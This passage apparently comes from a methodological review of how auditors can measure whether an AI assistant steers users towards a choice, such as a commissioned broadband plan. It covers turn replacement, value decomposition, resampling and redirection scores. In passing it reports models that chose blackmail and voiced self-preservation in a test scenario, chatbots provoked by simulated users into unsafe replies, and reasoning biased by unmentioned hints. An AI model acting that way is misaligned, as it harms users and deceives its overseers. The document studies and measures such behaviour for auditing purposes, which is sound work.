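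In 63.7% of these conversations, replacing at least one turn improved the score. Averaged over conversations, 31.5% of the replacements helped, 57.6% changed nothing and 10.8% hurt. The effect of replacing a turn was almost uncorrelated with how close it was to the end (a rank correlation of −.005), so an auditor can't assume that the last few replies matter most.

The 63.7% is probably too high as an estimate of how many failures had a turn that caused them, because it combines two very different groups. Replacing one turn changed failure into success in 76 of the 157 conversations marked right or wrong, and raised the score in 75 of the 80 graded conversations. When a score can move by small amounts and there are several attempts to raise it, at least one attempt is almost guaranteed to succeed.

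Chance could also explain many of the 76. The study compares each replay with the recorded failure and includes no reruns with the original turn. If a failed conversation had a 10% chance of succeeding on an unedited rerun, six reruns would produce at least one success 47% of the time, close to the 48.4% the study found. The true chance may be much lower because the models ran at temperature zero, although their answers still varied.

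The selection also makes replacements look more helpful than harmful. A conversation that scored zero can't score any lower, so all the harm must have come from the 80 graded conversations. In those, about 32% of the replacements lowered the score.

### Rewriting the first worrying reply

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, studied something closer to steering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played users with vulnerabilities such as depression or psychosis in 810 conversations with nine chatbots, and was instructed to provoke unsafe replies. The same model, acting separately as a judge, rated each reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). The researchers then branched each conversation at the first reply that scored 7 or more, if at least one more exchange followed. The number of branched conversations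 is 518 in the paper's methods but 482 in a figure caption.

In one experiment, the researchers wrote a calmer version of the user's message that came just before the worrying reply, and had the chatbot answer both versions. In the other, they wrote a safer version of the worrying reply and continued the conversation from both replies, with the simulated user writing new messages.

Both changes made the chatbot's next reply less worrying. The t statistics of −38.29 and −9.33 imply effects of about 1.7 and 0.4 standard deviations of the paired differences. Over the next five replies, the branch with the safer reply scored about 0.41 points lower, and the gap didn't shrink detectably. That gap is small for conversations that had already reached 7 on a ten-point scale.

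The two experiments don't show that the user's message matters four times as much as the chatbot's. The first measured the reply that directly answered the rewritten message. In the second, a simulated user who was still trying to provoke the chatbot sent a new message after the rewritten reply, and that message may have made the two branches more similar again.

Weilnhammer and colleagues generated new replies in both branches, so any tendency for an extreme conversation to become less extreme affects both. Choosing replies that scored 7 or more therefore doesn't bias these results the way choosing failures can. However, they had no neutral rewrite, such as a paraphrase that kept the worrying content, to show how much of the change came from rewording. For the first reply after the branch, the judge also read the earlier conversation, so a calmer history could have made the same reply seem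 safer. The ratings over five replies are less vulnerable to this because the judge saw each exchange alone.

### What to put in the gap

The replacement is the baseline for that turn, so changing it changes the question.

| Replacement | Question | In place of the explanation of upload speed |
|---|---|---|
| A placeholder | Did the content of this turn matter? | "Acknowledged" |
| Another draw from the same assistant | Did the ending depend on the luck of this draw? | Probably a similar explanation in other words |
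| A reply from the reference prompt or model | Did the assistant steer here, relative to that baseline? | An answer from an assistant with no commission at stake |
| A rewritten safe reply | Could a better reply have changed the ending? | An explanation that adds that R is cheaper |

The reference prompt is usually the right choice for testing an accusation of steering. A placeholder removes everything useful in the turn as well as any bias, so an honest explanation of upload speed could show a large effect. Redrawing the reply from the same assistant misses any bias that appears in every draw. If the commission makes the assistant praise S's price guarantee every time, the new reply will praise it too. Even with a reference reply, the deployed assistant still writes the later turns and may steer the user in those instead.

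A safe rewrite tests whether changing a turn can fix the outcome, which doesn't establish that the original turn caused it. Rewriting the assistant's last reply to say that R is the better plan may undo the effect of everything before it, even if the original reply was harmless. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible for an agent's failure if any of several corrected versions makes the run succeed. Under that rule, trying more corrections can increase the number of steps counted as responsible but never reduce it. If each correction had a 10% chance of succeeding by luck, five attempts would implicate a harmless step 41% of the time.

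Placeholder text can itself affect the model's later replies. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, replaced GPT-5.2's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, mostly Wikipedia passages. In one conversation, the model apologised because its earlier replies had been "unrelated garbage text". This may make a model more cautious, and the auditor could mistake that caution for an effect of removing the original reply. The researchers also tried one-sentence summaries, which are less jarring, but a summary of a biased reply may preserve the bias.

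Handwritten replacements can also make an effect look too small. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) edited models' written reasoning in a test scenario where the model could blackmail someone. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns barely changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had generated at that point changed the rate much more. The study edited reasoning rather than dialogue, but an auditor who wants a reply that leaves out upload speed could similarly sample many replies from the model and keep those that don't mention it.

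Pakhomov and Nijkamp also list the option of keeping the words but changing the speaker. The auditor can put the explanation of upload speed in a review that the user pastes in, then test whether the model gives the explanation more weight when it comes from the model's own earlier reply.

### User messages that answer a missing reply

After the explanation of upload speed, the recorded user asks how "those two" plans differ. If the auditor replaces the explanation with "Acknowledged", nobody has named any plans, and the model has to guess which two the user means. This problem is likely to be common, because only 36.4% of users' later messages in the real chats that Huang and colleagues studied made sense without the earlier conversation. According to *PersonaForge* (2026), users explicitly pointed out errors in 38.7% of multi-turn sessions with AI agents. In a replay, such a correction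 may refer to a mistake that the replacement removed.

Replayed user messages can carry over the original assistant's influence even when they still make sense in the new conversation. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep track of a simulated user's changing requirements. In scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed, the failing model passed 45.8% of the time when given the user messages from the successful conversation. The passing model failed 54.2% of the time when given the messages from the failed conversation. Replaying a model's own earlier conversation changed the verdict in only 3.6% of cases. Verdicts are probably more likely to change by chance in scenarios where models disagree, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

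The problem hardly showed in the average pass rates, which were 35.0% with replayed messages and 36.5% with a responsive simulated user. In a steering audit, this carry-over would make the replaced turn look less important than it was.

Some signs that the recorded user messages no longer fit the conversation are easy to find, such as regenerated replies that ask what the user means or answer a question that nobody asked. The auditor can also label each user message in advance as self-contained or dependent on the previous reply, then compare the effects of turns followed by each kind. If turns followed by dependent messages show much smaller effects, replaying the recorded messages may be hiding part of those turns' effects.

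One solution is to stop at the next reply, so no later message has to fit the changed conversation, but this misses delayed effects. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) stops there after rewriting a participant's message, and analyses the results with an exact McNemar test, which uses only the pairs whose outcome changed. If 12 recommendations move towards S and 2 move away, chance would produce a split at least that uneven 1.3% of the time.

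*Tokengeist* (2026) instead keeps its replays close to the recorded conversation by drawing four candidate replies at a time and choosing the one most similar to the original. This helps the user's messages fit, but in a steering audit it would discard the replies that differ most, which are the ones that could show an effect.

### Two turns that can each do the job

Suppose that in a longer conversation, the assistant mentions S's fixed price in two separate replies. The auditor keeps or replaces each one, leaves the rest of the history as recorded, and regenerates only the final recommendation. These are the shares recommending S:

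| | Second mention kept | Second mention replaced |
|---|---|---|
| First mention kept | 48% | 46% |
| First mention replaced | 47% | 25% |

Replacing both replies lowers the share by 23 points, but replacing either one alone lowers it by only 1 or 2 points, so neither would seem to matter if turns were tested one at a time.

*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) measured the same problem in questions about long documents that state a fact more than once. For 41% to 56% of the items, hiding one copy suggested that the model didn't need it, but hiding every copy changed the answer. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the problem in teams of AI agents, where removing an agent has no effect if an identical copy can do its work.

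When turns are redundant, replacing any one of them has a small effect, but replacing them together has a large one. An auditor who finds that no single turn matters should therefore replace all the earlier replies at once before drawing a conclusion. Testing every pair takes many replays, since ten turns make 45 pairs. Grouping replies by the point they make, and removing each point wherever it appears, usually takes fewer.

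A point can also return after the auditor removes it. Macar and colleagues found that models often restated a deleted idea later in their reasoning. In the broadband replay, the complaint about frozen calls could prompt the assistant to explain upload speed one turn late, which would make the effect of the original explanation look small. Searching the regenerated replies for the missing point will reveal this. Macar and colleagues also calculated effects using only the branches where the idea never came back. That helps, but those branches may differ from the others in other ways, because the researchers didn't randomly choose which branches the idea returned in.

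The opposite happens when two turns work only in combination. Replacing either one removes the whole effect, so the single-turn effects add up to twice the total. Getting shares that add up to the total requires a different method.

### The largest of many effects

An auditor who tests every turn will want to report the one with the largest effect. Suppose there are ten turns, with 200 replays per arm for each. Near a 50% rate, each estimated effect has a standard error of about 5 points. Even if no turn has an effect, the largest estimated push towards S will average 7.7 points.

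Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that it arises when the same data are used both to choose a treatment and to estimate its effect, and that it worsens with more noise and lessens with a larger true effect. According to *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024), the overestimate is especially large when there are many close competitors. A conversation in which every reply pushes gently towards S is such a case. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes overestimating the chosen treatment from choosing the wrong one, and an auditor of such a conversation could easily make both mistakes.

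The simplest protection is to choose the turn with one batch of replays, then estimate its effect with a new batch that reruns both the original and the replacement. If the first estimate was mostly luck, the second will be much smaller. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* includes a partial check of this kind. For 60 conversations, the researchers took the replacement with the largest effect and ran it twice more. In 43 of them, all three runs agreed on whether the replacement helped, hurt or made no difference. The other 17 changed category at least once, even at temperature zero.

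An auditor with many recordings can avoid the selection by naming a turn in advance, such as the assistant's opening question, and averaging its effect over all the conversations.

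## Dividing the total effect among the turns

Because turns can be redundant or work only in combination, their separate effects don't have to add up to the total. To get shares that do add up, an auditor can track a single number through the conversation, which is the chance that the user ends up choosing S if a reference assistant takes over from that point. That chance is the value of the history:

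V(h) = E[ Y | history h, reference assistant writes every later reply ]

As before, Y is 1 if the user picks S and 0 if not. The reference assistant is whatever the auditor chose as the baseline. An assistant turn contributes the value just after it minus the value just before it, and the user's turns account for the remaining changes. Here are invented values for the broadband conversation:

| Event | Value afterwards | Assistant's contribution | User's contribution |
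|---|---|---|---|
| User says they work from home | 0.20 | | |
| Assistant asks about video calls | 0.22 | +0.02 | |
| User says their calls freeze | 0.21 | | −0.01 |
| Assistant explains upload speed and names R and S | 0.45 | +0.24 | |
| User asks how R and S differ | 0.43 | | −0.02 |
| Assistant compares their prices | 0.50 | +0.07 | |
| User picks S | 1 | | +0.50 |
| Total | | +0.33 | +0.47 |

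The two totals add up to 0.80, which is the rise from 0.20 to 1. Most of the assistant's share comes from the explanation of upload speed, even though that reply favoured R as much as S.

The assistant's contributions measure how far its replies moved the odds, whatever the user then did. If the user had picked R at the end, their last step would have been −0.50 and the overall change −0.20, but the assistant's contributions would still total 0.33. Dividing 0.33 by the actual overall change of 0.80 therefore doesn't show that the assistant was 41% responsible for the choice.

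The 0.24 means that of 100 users with the same history, about 24 more would end up with S after this explanation than after the reference assistant's reply. It doesn't mean there is a 24% chance that the explanation changed this user's mind. One transcript can't show whether this user would have chosen S anyway.

### Why the contributions average to the effect

Number the assistant's turns from 1 to T, and let hₜ be the history just before reply aₜ. The assistant's contribution C and the user's contribution U at each turn are

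Cₜ = V(hₜ, aₜ) − V(hₜ)

Uₜ = V(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ, aₜ)

The final value is the outcome Y itself. When we add up all the contributions, every value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

Σ (Cₜ + Uₜ) = Y − V(h₁)

This is true of every single conversation. Now average over many conversations with the deployed assistant. V(hₜ, aₜ) is the average of V(hₜ₊₁) over all the messages a user might send next, so the user's contributions average zero, provided that the user model behind the values responds as real users do. That leaves

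E[ Σ Cₜ ] = E[Y(actual)] − E[V(h₁)] = τ

since the average of V(h₁) is the outcome when the reference assistant writes every reply, which is the baseline arm. With 34% of users picking S in one arm and 22% in the other, the assistant's contributions must average 0.12 per conversation.

This is the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved for agents that collect rewards over time. In their notation,

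η(π̃) − η(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[ A(s, a) ]

π̃ is the policy under study, π is the reference, η is a policy's average reward, and γ discounts later rewards. The "advantage" A(s, a) corresponds to Cₜ. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) discusses versions for a fixed number of steps, which are closer to a conversation.

The average in the lemma is over situations that π̃ reaches, although the advantages are calculated for π. An auditor therefore needs histories from the deployed assistant. Suppose the deployed assistant pushes S only after users complain about frozen calls, and the reference assistant never asks about calls. The complaint would rarely come up in histories recorded with the reference assistant, so an audit based on them would mostly miss the push.

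The auditor also must not select conversations by how they ended. Suppose the deployed assistant is identical to the reference. Half of its replies raise the value from 0.20 to 0.40, and the other half lower it to 0. The contributions average zero, as they should. But everyone who picked S must have received a reply that raised the value, so among buyers the assistant's contribution averages +0.20. A regulator who looked only at complaints from people who bought S would wrongly conclude that the assistant steers users.

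### What the division depends on

The division depends on the reference assistant. Suppose a new reference explains upload speed whenever users complain about video calls. The values for the same transcript might then be 0.26, 0.28, 0.42, 0.45, 0.43, 0.50 and 1. Most of the rise before the final choice now comes with the user's complaint, because this reference would have explained upload speed anyway. The assistant's total falls from 0.33 to 0.12, and the user's rises from 0.47 to 0.62.

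The method credits a turn only with the effect it would have if the reference assistant continued the conversation from there. If an opening question matters because the deployed assistant later exploits the answer, the method gives most of the credit to the later reply. The Shapley value is an alternative that divides credit more equally between such turns, by averaging each turn's effect over every order in which the turns could be fixed at what actually happened.

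Shah tested the Shapley value on an artificial agent whose outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong, and each step goes wrong 30% of the time. The estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45. If we instead track the value (here, the chance of a bad outcome) after each step, with the agent as its own reference, the first mistake raises it from 0.09 to 0.30 and the second raises it to 1, so the shares are 0.21 and 0.70. Both methods divide the same total of 0.91. For a conversation, though, the Shapley value requires keeping a later reply while redrawing an earlier one, so the later reply may respond to something nobody said. Tracking the value avoids this because it keeps the recorded conversation up to a given turn and redraws everything after it.

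The values also depend on the user model, usually a simulator. Suppose that with the reference assistant, simulated users pick S 18% of the time and real users pick it 22% of the time. Real users of the deployed assistant pick it 34% of the time. If the assistant's contributions average 0.10, the user's must average 0.06, because 0.18 + 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.34. With a correct user model, the user's contributions would average zero, apart from sampling error. Breaking them down by turn shows where real users depart from the simulation. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a related result, which decomposes the difference between one policy's values in two environments into errors at each step.

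A zero average is some reassurance about how the simulator models users' reactions to the deployed assistant, but the simulator could still be wrong about how they would react to the reference assistant. Checking that requires a baseline arm with real people.

### Estimating the values

The auditor can estimate each value by resampling:

1. Cut the recorded conversation just before and just after each assistant turn.
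2. From each cut, let the reference assistant and a user simulator finish the conversation 100 times.
3. Use the share of these continuations that end in S as the value at that cut.
4. Subtract neighbouring values.

In this method, the reference assistant writes all later replies, even when they follow the deployed assistant's original reply, whereas in single-turn replacement the deployed assistant writes the replies after the changed turn.

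With 100 continuations per cut, the second turn's contribution of 0.24 has a 95% interval of about 0.11 to 0.37, and the assistant's total of 0.33 has an interval of about 0.11 to 0.55. The opening question's 0.02 is indistinguishable from zero. Measuring it with a standard error of 0.01 would take about 3,300 continuations per cut. The estimates always add up to the total, because an error that raises one contribution lowers the next. The auditor therefore can't use the sum to check whether they are accurate.

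As with single-turn replacement, both values in a subtraction should come from restarts. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) does this when testing whether a model can repair another agent's failed run by changing one action, and calls the rerun of the original action a "paired placebo". It uses only five continuations per arm, so each success rate moves in steps of 20 percentage points, but it averages the results over 62 failed runs.

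The estimates also depend on the quality of the continuations. *RTPO* (2026) trains agents with the same subtraction and warns that errors later in a continuation can hide the value of a good turn. Similarly, a reference assistant that confuses users in its later replies would make the contributions of earlier ones harder to measure.

### Resampling a model's reasoning

Researchers have already used this kind of resampling on the written reasoning that some models produce before answering. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, chose ten maths problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each, averaging 144 sentences. For every sentence Sᵢ, they compared the final answers from 100 continuations that kept it with those from continuations in which the model wrote a new sentence Tᵢ instead:

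importance(Sᵢ) = KL( p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) )

A is the final answer with the original sentence, A′ is the final answer with the new sentence, and ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. Sentences containing plans or expressions of doubt were more important on average than those containing recalled facts or calculations.

Stopping the model after each sentence and forcing it to answer gave a different result, with calculations having the largest effects. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It was on course to answer 20, but in its thirteenth sentence it set out to convert the number to decimal first, and the chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, jumped. Forcing an answer at that point missed the effect because the model hadn't yet done the conversion. For the same reason, asking users to choose a plan right after each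 turn would miss any delayed effect of the question about video calls.

To use this method on dialogue, an auditor should subtract the chances of picking S, which keeps the sign, instead of using KL divergence. The auditor should also drop the condition that Tᵢ differs in meaning, so that the contributions add up. Suppose a fifth of the reference assistant's replies at the second turn also explain upload speed and lead to a value of 0.45, while the rest lead to 0.15. The value before the turn is 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.21, so the contribution is 0.45 − 0.21 = 0.24. Leaving out the similar replies gives 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30, which instead measures how much it matters whether the assistant explains upload speed at all.

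*Thought Anchors* uses the model itself as the baseline, so signed contributions would average to zero over all its solutions. The method finds the sentences that decided the answer, but it can't show that an instruction or a hint pushed the model towards that answer.

*Thought Branches*, which the previous section cited on edited reasoning, came closer to measuring steering. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They picked 40 pieces of reasoning that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they put the first sentence of each, then the first two, and so on, into a prompt without the hint and had the model finish each version 100 times. The unhinted model serves as the reference assistant. The share of completions choosing the hinted answer usually rose gradually as they included more sentences,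 and Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint biases the reasoning a little at a time.

Some of that rise comes from the selection. Reasoning chosen because it ended in B will, on average, make B more likely as more of it is included, even without a hint. Unhinted reasoning that also ended in B would be a fair comparison. The other evidence doesn't depend on this selection. Across the full set, the word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often with a hint.

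Their experiment on job applications used the signed version:

effect = E[ p(yes | sentences 1 to i) − p(yes | sentences 1 to i − 1) ]

This is the change in value at sentence i, with an interview as the outcome. They generated 500 pieces of reasoning for each version of eight résumés, continued each one only once from every sentence, and averaged the effects within groups of similar sentences. Sentences that called the candidate overqualified were among those that most reduced the chance of an interview. An auditor could likewise pool all replies that mention S's price guarantee and estimate their average contribution with very few continuations per conversation.

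In the test where models could blackmail someone, Macar and colleagues also counted how many times they had to redraw a sentence before its idea stayed out of the reasoning. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after roughly one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision (a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Planning sentences were harder to remove and affected the decision more. In a conversation, if a sales point keeps returning after the auditor removes it, the cause is probably a standing instruction or habit, and the turn where it first appeared matters less.

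An auditor can also measure the effect of individual tokens within a reply. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, resampled GPT-3.5's answers at every token and used a statistical test for abrupt changes. Sometimes a single token, even a punctuation mark, redirected the answer. For a broadband conversation, it makes sense to first find the turn that contributed most, then resample only within that reply.

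A reasoning trace has only one speaker, so none of these studies had to separate a model's contribution from a user's. In a dialogue, every continuation also depends on the user simulator.

### Reusing the same random draws

Resampling compares averages. Counterfactual token generation asks what one particular text would have been if something in it had been different and the luck of sampling had stayed the same. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, build it on a standard way of sampling:

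tokenᵢ = the t that maximises log pᵢ(t) + gᵢ(t)

pᵢ(t) is the model's probability for token t, and gᵢ(t) is a random number from the Gumbel distribution, which makes each token come up with its proper probability. The researchers save the state of the random number generator, change a word, and regenerate the rest with the same numbers. If the change makes the original token relatively more likely than its rivals, the model picks it again.

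In one example, Llama 3 8B wrote a story in which Captain Lyra finds a treasure and ends up alone. The researchers changed her name to Maeve. The story diverged after a few words when the model used fresh random draws. It followed the original for longer when the model reused the original draws, but Maeve then wished for her lost love and got him back. Reusing the draws also kept the text closer to the original in 2,000 answers to real users' questions.

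The method depends on an assumption about the sampler that can't be confirmed from the model's output. Suppose the assistant recommends S with probability 48% under the commission prompt and 21% under the plain prompt, and a recorded reply under the commission prompt did recommend S. If this were a single choice between S and everything else, Gumbel sampling would imply a 44% chance (21 out of 48) that the plain prompt would also have produced S. Another sampler could have the same two rates but use its random numbers so that no draw gives S under both prompts, which would make that chance 0%.

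An auditor who runs the model knows which sampler it uses. If the random draws weren't saved, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows how to infer possible draws from the text. But nobody can save and reuse whatever made a real person hesitate between R and S, so this method doesn't solve the problem of the individual user either.

The same draws can also favour the wrong reply when the context changes. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi et al., 2025) describes a game where an agent chooses option 2, hiding from a bear. In the next scene, option 2 is confronting a lion. Reusing the draws makes option 2 more likely, even though the agent's original choice was cautious. The paper proposes classifying the original choice by its meaning and favouring choices with the same meaning in the new context, which only requires sampling replies.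 An auditor could use this method when a reply chooses "the second plan on the list" and the two arms list the plans in different orders.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) compares fresh and reused draws in an artificial four-step chain. Step 2 looks up a fact, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Step 4 copies the fact 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the values from steps 2 and 4, and steps 1 and 3 have no influence. In a run where the fact was 1 and step 4 copied it, the outcome was 1. The first two columns of results show how the expected outcome changes when a step is redrawn. The last column shows the results of the value method for the same run, with the agent as its own reference.

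| Step | Redrawn, fresh draws afterwards | Redrawn, same draws afterwards | Value after minus value before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no influence | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, looks up the fact | −0.50 | −0.50 | +0.45 |
| 3, no influence | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, acts on the fact | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.05 |

With fresh draws, a useless step looks exactly as important as the decisive one. Either reusing the draws or subtracting neighbouring values fixes this. However, in the one run in ten where step 4 reverses the fact, reusing the draws gives step 2 an effect of exactly zero, because its direct influence and its influence through step 4 cancel out. Subtracting neighbouring values still detects both steps in that run, giving +0.45 for step 2 and −0.45 for step 4 if the fact was 1.

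Reusing draws also reduces noise when comparing two arms. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, found that it cut the number of samples needed to compare models on standard tests by up to 75%, without changing the average difference. The saving depends on the two models tending to succeed or fail on the same draws. In the idealised choice between S and everything else, the saving would be about half. The method assumes that both arms use the same vocabulary, which is always true of two prompts for the same model.

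The benefit will probably shrink over a long conversation, because once the two arms differ by a few words, the same random numbers apply to different sentences. Hosted models also add noise. Mahale cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different texts.

### The cost of a ten-turn conversation

A conversation with ten assistant turns has 20 cuts, one before and one after each turn. Finishing the conversation from the first cut takes 20 model calls, ten for the assistant and ten for the simulated user. The second cut takes 19, and so on down to 1 for the last. The total is 210 calls with one continuation per cut, or 21,000 with 100.

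If each message is 150 tokens long, those calls use about 43 million input tokens and about 3 million output tokens, not counting system prompts. At an illustrative $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, the analysis costs about $59. Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the number of calls and increases the number of input tokens nearly eightfold.

The auditor starts every branch from the recorded conversation. Branching again at every turn of every continuation would take far more computation, because the number of branches grows exponentially with the length of the dialogue. *MICA* (2026), a method for training emotional-support chatbots, avoids comparing replies from matched histories for this reason.

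Testing a single suspect turn takes far fewer calls. For the second of ten turns, the two cuts need 3,500. Across 1,000 conversations, one continuation per cut is enough to estimate each turn's average contribution with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. This takes 210,000 calls.

Another model could read the transcript first and suggest which turns to test. Shah cites a figure showing that models correctly name the step that caused an agent's failure only about 14% of the time. Canale and Soulis report better results on a different task, in which the best of 13 models chose one action to replace and raised the success rate 51.3 points above the placebo. Replacing an action may repair a run even if that action didn't cause the failure, but the auditor could still use such suggestions to decide which turns to test with the first few thousand calls.

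## Measuring direction from logs that cannot be rerun

Replaying a turn or resampling the rest of a conversation requires running the model that produced it. Outside researchers often have only transcripts, because the company has retired the model, changed its instructions or never offered access to the version people used. They can still measure from transcripts how much each message changed the course of a conversation, but it is much harder to attribute a user's choice to the assistant.

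### How much one message redirects the next

Nguyen, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a turn for the better*, built such a measure for Talkspace, a platform where patients and therapists exchange text messages. A therapist's message has a high redirection score if it made the patient's actual reply much more likely than it would have been if the therapist had simply repeated their previous message. The calculation has four steps:

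1. Take four consecutive messages: the therapist's previous message, the patient's answer, the therapist's new message, and the patient's reply to it.
2. Have a language model estimate p, the probability of that last reply given the patient's answer and the therapist's new message.
3. Put the therapist's previous message in place of the new one, and estimate q, the probability of the same reply.
4. Take the logarithm of the ratio of the odds:

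R = log [ (p / (1 − p)) / (q / (1 − q)) ]

In the broadband conversation, suppose the user's question about how R and S differ had a probability of 0.02 after the explanation of upload speed, but would have had a probability of 0.0025 if the assistant had just asked about video calls again. The odds are 0.0204 and 0.0025, their ratio is about 8.1, and R is about 2.1. An R of zero would mean that the explanation made the user's question neither more nor less likely.

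Nguyen and colleagues considered leaving out the therapist's message and using silence as the reference. They rejected this because the patient would then be replying to themselves, which would make almost any reply look improbable. If the user's question had a probability of 0.0001 after silence, the score would be 5.3, and even "I see" might score high. The two probabilities would also depend on different amounts of context. Repetition avoids both problems, although it is unnatural too, since a person who hears the same question twice is likely to point that out.

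The method works without the original speakers. Nguyen and colleagues estimated both probabilities with Gemma-2B, a small open model they trained on 8,000 therapy conversations kept out of the analysis. A researcher with enough chat logs could do the same for users' replies to an assistant.

Whole replies have tiny probabilities, so R is almost exactly log(p/q). Its average over the replies people gave estimates the KL divergence between the distributions of replies expected after the actual message and after a repeat. KL divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction, so an auditor who uses it to select turns still needs to score their direction.

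To validate the measure, one author looked at ten pairs of short exchanges without knowing which measure had selected them. Each pair contained the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring messages from one therapy. In all ten pairs, the author judged the higher-scoring message to be more redirecting. This is encouraging, but these were extreme cases, and ten out of ten is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 69%.

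They also shuffled the messages within each session, which reduced average redirection from 6.40 to −0.025. This drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because shuffling makes the therapist's new and previous messages interchangeable. Swapping them only reverses the sign of R, so the shuffled average would be close to zero even with a poor language model.

### What the therapy study found

Among 3,764 therapies with at least ten sessions, both patients and therapists redirected less in the last five sessions than in the first five, but the patient's share of the redirection rose. Nguyen and colleagues also compared two groups of 817 therapies. In one group, patients abandoned therapy because they were dissatisfied, and in the other, they did not ask to leave. Over the first three sessions, patients' average redirection was 6.06 in the abandoned therapies and 6.91 in the others. Therapists'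 redirection did not differ detectably between the groups.

These patterns disappeared after shuffling, which Nguyen and colleagues took as evidence that they come from the flow of conversation. But shuffling brings every average close to zero, so it would remove a trend whatever its cause. Messages also became shorter as therapy went on, and because the score is a sum over the words of a reply, shorter replies alone can lower it. Nguyen and colleagues accept that changes in length need more work. Dividing each score by the length of the reply would be a simple first check.

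The results are also observational. Patients who redirect less may be more depressed or less talkative, and more likely to leave for those reasons.

### Orientation, similarity and uptake

Nguyen and colleagues compared redirection with three other measures, each tested on its own ten pairs.

| Measure | What it captures | Matches with the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Redirection | Whether a message changed what the other person said next | 10 of 10 |
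| Similarity difference | Whether the reply resembles the new message more than the same speaker's previous one | 8 of 10 |
| Orientation | Whether a message looks forward to a new target or back at what someone has said | 5 of 10 |
| Uptake | Whether the reply answers or builds on the message | 4 of 10 |

With so few pairs, we can't tell whether redirection really beats similarity difference, but the measures do answer different questions.

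Orientation, from *Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations* (2020), measures what a speaker attempts with a message, regardless of the actual reply. If the assistant asks "Shall we look at S?" and the user keeps complaining about frozen calls, orientation is high and redirection is low. Patients' orientation was about the same in the abandoned therapies as in the others. Nguyen and colleagues infer that these patients tried to redirect as often, but their therapists went along less.

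Similarity misses brief agreement. "Yes, please" accepts an offer to compare R and S without repeating any of its words. *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026), a study of group problem-solving, therefore counts endorsements separately. It also subtracts the similarity between randomly sampled messages, because people working on the same task use similar words anyway. A broadband audit would need the same correction, since nearly every message mentions a plan.

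Uptake comes from classroom research, where it measures how teachers build on what students say. The version in *Edu-ConvoKit* (2024), a software library for classroom data, labels only replies to student contributions of at least five words. Uptake can be high even when the conversation doesn't change direction. If the assistant sympathises about frozen calls and the user describes them in more detail, the user's reply builds on the assistant's message, but the user was already talking about frozen calls.

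None of the four measures includes another assistant as a baseline, so a redirection score of 2.1 for the explanation of upload speed does not show whether an assistant with no commission at stake would have scored the same.

### Followed suggestions in 825,000 ChatGPT turns

*Bowling with ChatGPT* measured a simpler kind of influence, the uptake of an assistant's suggestions. Participants obtained their chat histories through their right of access under EU data protection law, and donated 825,000 turns from December 2022 to January 2026. Each had at least 100 conversations, so the sample represents regular users.

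GPT-4o labelled the turns with an entailment test, which checks whether one text implies another. The first text was the assistant's message followed by the user's reply, and the second stated that the user had accepted the proposed follow-up or given the requested information. A turn counted as a followed suggestion if the first text implied the second, as a declined suggestion if the first contradicted the second, and as having no suggestion otherwise. Users followed a suggestion in 18.3% of turns and declined one in 24.6%, so they followed about 43% of the suggestions they received.

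To check the labels, two of the authors annotated 262 turns from 50 conversations, and a third settled their disagreements. GPT-4o's labels were correct 75% of the time. Labelling every turn "no suggestion" would have been correct about 57% of the time if the sample resembled the full dataset. Errors this frequent could have produced the 6-point gap between declined and followed suggestions.

The share of conversations with at least one followed suggestion rose from about 11% before the release of GPT-4o in May 2024 to almost 50% afterwards. An increase is plausible because newer models end more of their replies with an offer or a question, but its size is uncertain for three reasons.

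The paper's description of the result switches between turns and conversations. The paper also states that conversations without any suggestion remained the majority throughout, so fewer than half contained one. That is too few to include both the almost 50% in which users followed a suggestion and the others in which they declined every one.

Longer conversations are also more likely to include a followed suggestion. If users follow a suggestion in 10% of turns, 19% of two-turn conversations and 47% of six-turn conversations will include at least one followed suggestion. Conversations with suggestions did get longer after GPT-4o. The researchers think successful steering encourages longer conversations, but their definition would also count more conversations as successfully steered simply because they were longer.

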